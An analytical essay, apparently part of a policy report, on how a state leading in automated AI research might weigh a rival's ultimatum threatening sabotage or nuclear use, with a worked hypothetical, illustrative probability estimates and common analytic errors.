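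A threat is most reassuring when compliance removes the reason to carry it out. Threats of sabotage can come close to this, because a trailing state that wants only to stop its rival's programme has no reason to attack after the programme has stopped. If the trailing state also wants to overtake its rival, it still has a strong reason to continue the sabotage. The leading state can learn which aim the trailing state has by watching whether it halts its own programme.

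The trailing state needs assurance too, because the leader would still have its chips, models and researchers after a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic, because a rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to last only until it does.

One proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This would suit a promise not to resume automated research fairly well, because that research would need the chips. But a state with very powerful AI might be able to take them back by force, or might have grown so rich that it no longer cared about losing them.

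The frightened regime in the example values a settlement at 60, losing the race because of a secret resumption at −150, and its best alternative, a campaign of ten acts of covert sabotage, at −15. It would therefore prefer the settlement as long as it thought the chance of cheating was below 36 percent, while the leading state would tolerate only a 4.4 percent chance. These figures depend on invented values, but they suggest that the leading state may be the harder of the two to reassure.

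### An ultimatum over automated research

The hypothetical case below combines all the steps. The leading state's laboratories have let AI systems take over most of their research. The trailing state has several hundred nuclear warheads and an AI industry nine months behind the leader's. It publicly demands that the laboratories stop within 60 days, offers to stop similar work of its own, and says it will otherwise use every means available. It also puts part of its missile force on alert.

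The leading state wants to know what would happen in the year after a refusal. Sabotage here means any attempt to disrupt the programme by cyberattack or physical damage, whether or not it succeeds. Nuclear use means any nuclear attack by the trailing state, including one that began with an accident. The ranges illustrate how to reason about such a case and are not forecasts for any real country.

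The first judgment, about the stakes, is whether the trailing regime thinks it has at least an even chance of falling if it loses. The spread of automated research supports a high estimate. But Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. The governments may also disagree about how close the danger is, because AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable, as CNAS warns. A range of 40 to 60 percent seems reasonable before considering how the regime has behaved.

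The means are not in doubt. The trailing state has capable hackers, and its nuclear weapons still work.

Covert sabotage benefits calm and frightened regimes alike, so even a calm one may well carry out a threat of sabotage after a refusal. A frightened regime would order a nuclear strike only if it misjudged the consequences or believed that a limited strike would end the crisis. The nuclear alert could also get out of control without such an order.

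The next step is to update the estimate using the regime's signals. Suppose a frightened regime would order a partial alert 60 percent of the time, and a calm one would do so as a bluff 30 percent of the time. An alert would then raise the chance that the regime is frightened from 40–60 percent to 57–75 percent. A public speech would hardly change the estimate.

Obedience matters much more for the nuclear threat, since officers whose country is at peace may refuse to start a nuclear war.

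| | Sabotage | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| The regime is frightened | 57–75% | 57–75% |
| A frightened regime gives the order | 85–95% | 0.5–5% |
| A calm regime gives the order | 50–80% | Close to 0 |
| Subordinates carry it out | 90–98% | 50–90% |
| The crisis escalates without such an order | Not applicable | 0.2–3% |
| Chance in the year after a refusal | About 60–90% | About 0.3–6% |

For sabotage, the low end is (0.57 × 0.85 + 0.43 × 0.5) × 0.9, or 63 percent. For nuclear use, the high end is 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.9, plus 3 percentage points for unplanned escalation, or about 6 percent. Each range combines all the low inputs or all the high ones, so the true probability is more likely to be near the middle than at either end.

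The sabotage range is the chance of an attempt. If 15 to 40 percent of such campaigns delayed the programme by six months, the chance of such a delay would be 9 to 36 percent. That is below the 42 percent implied by Delaney's figures, mainly because these inputs reflect more doubt that sabotage works.

The nuclear range is wide because nobody knows how often a frightened regime would order a nuclear strike. The low and high estimates of that frequency differ by a factor of ten. Evidence about the rival leader's private beliefs or his officers' orders might narrow the range, but more intelligence about the rival's hackers would not narrow it much.

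The leading state's best response also depends on assurance, meaning how far complying would remove the threats. Complying probably wouldn't end the sabotage, because the rival would still want to spy on the programme and could easily leave hidden access in the laboratories' networks. Some nuclear risk would also remain, because the alert might continue while inspectors checked that research had stopped. If complying left a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, the leading state should give in only if refusing carried a risk above 3.7 percent, up from 2.7 percent with perfect assurance. The 3.7 percent threshold lies inside the estimated range, so the leading state can't dismiss the ultimatum as a bluff, but the case for complying isn't clear either. It would have good reason to use the 60 days to find out whether its rival would accept a narrower concession that is easier to verify.

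### Errors that recur

One common error is to treat fear as intent. In assessments that make this error, nearly all the evidence for an attack shows only alarm, such as military journal articles expressing worry. In the hypothetical, the regime is more likely than not to be frightened, but even if it is, the chance that it orders a nuclear strike is at most 5 percent.

Analysts also typically treat past bluffs as proof that the next threat is a bluff, without asking what was at stake in the earlier warnings. If China let earlier "final warnings" lapse because the issues were minor, and would have done so whether or not it was ready to fight over AI, those lapses are no evidence about whether it would carry out an AI ultimatum. Iran, for example, left the Strait of Hormuz open for years and closed it only when it thought its survival was at stake.

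Another mistake is to assume that a state makes decisions as a single person would. An assessment that repeatedly uses phrases like "Beijing wants" or "Washington will" without naming anyone probably makes this mistake. Delaney uses this simplification openly, and considers it somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the decisions about AI. The assumption can mislead both sides. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes how, in 2017, President Trump threatened North Korea on Twitter while two members of his cabinet wrote a much softer newspaper article. A North Korean official said he could not understand how they could contradict the president so clearly. A trailing state might be just as puzzled if an American president promised to halt automated research and a company's chief executive promised investors that it would continue.

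The last error is to ignore how the leading state's own preparations affect its rival's choice. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure rivals by tightening oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, but they warn that doing so might convince a rival that such weapons were coming. Speeding up has a more direct effect. Mazarr points out that a state able to reach superintelligence before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike, which gives the rival a reason to strike earlier. An analyst makes this error by keeping the same estimate after the leading state changes its behaviour. If an analyst put the chance of sabotage at 70 percent in March, and the leading state moved its best models to a secret site in April, the analyst needs a new estimate by May.
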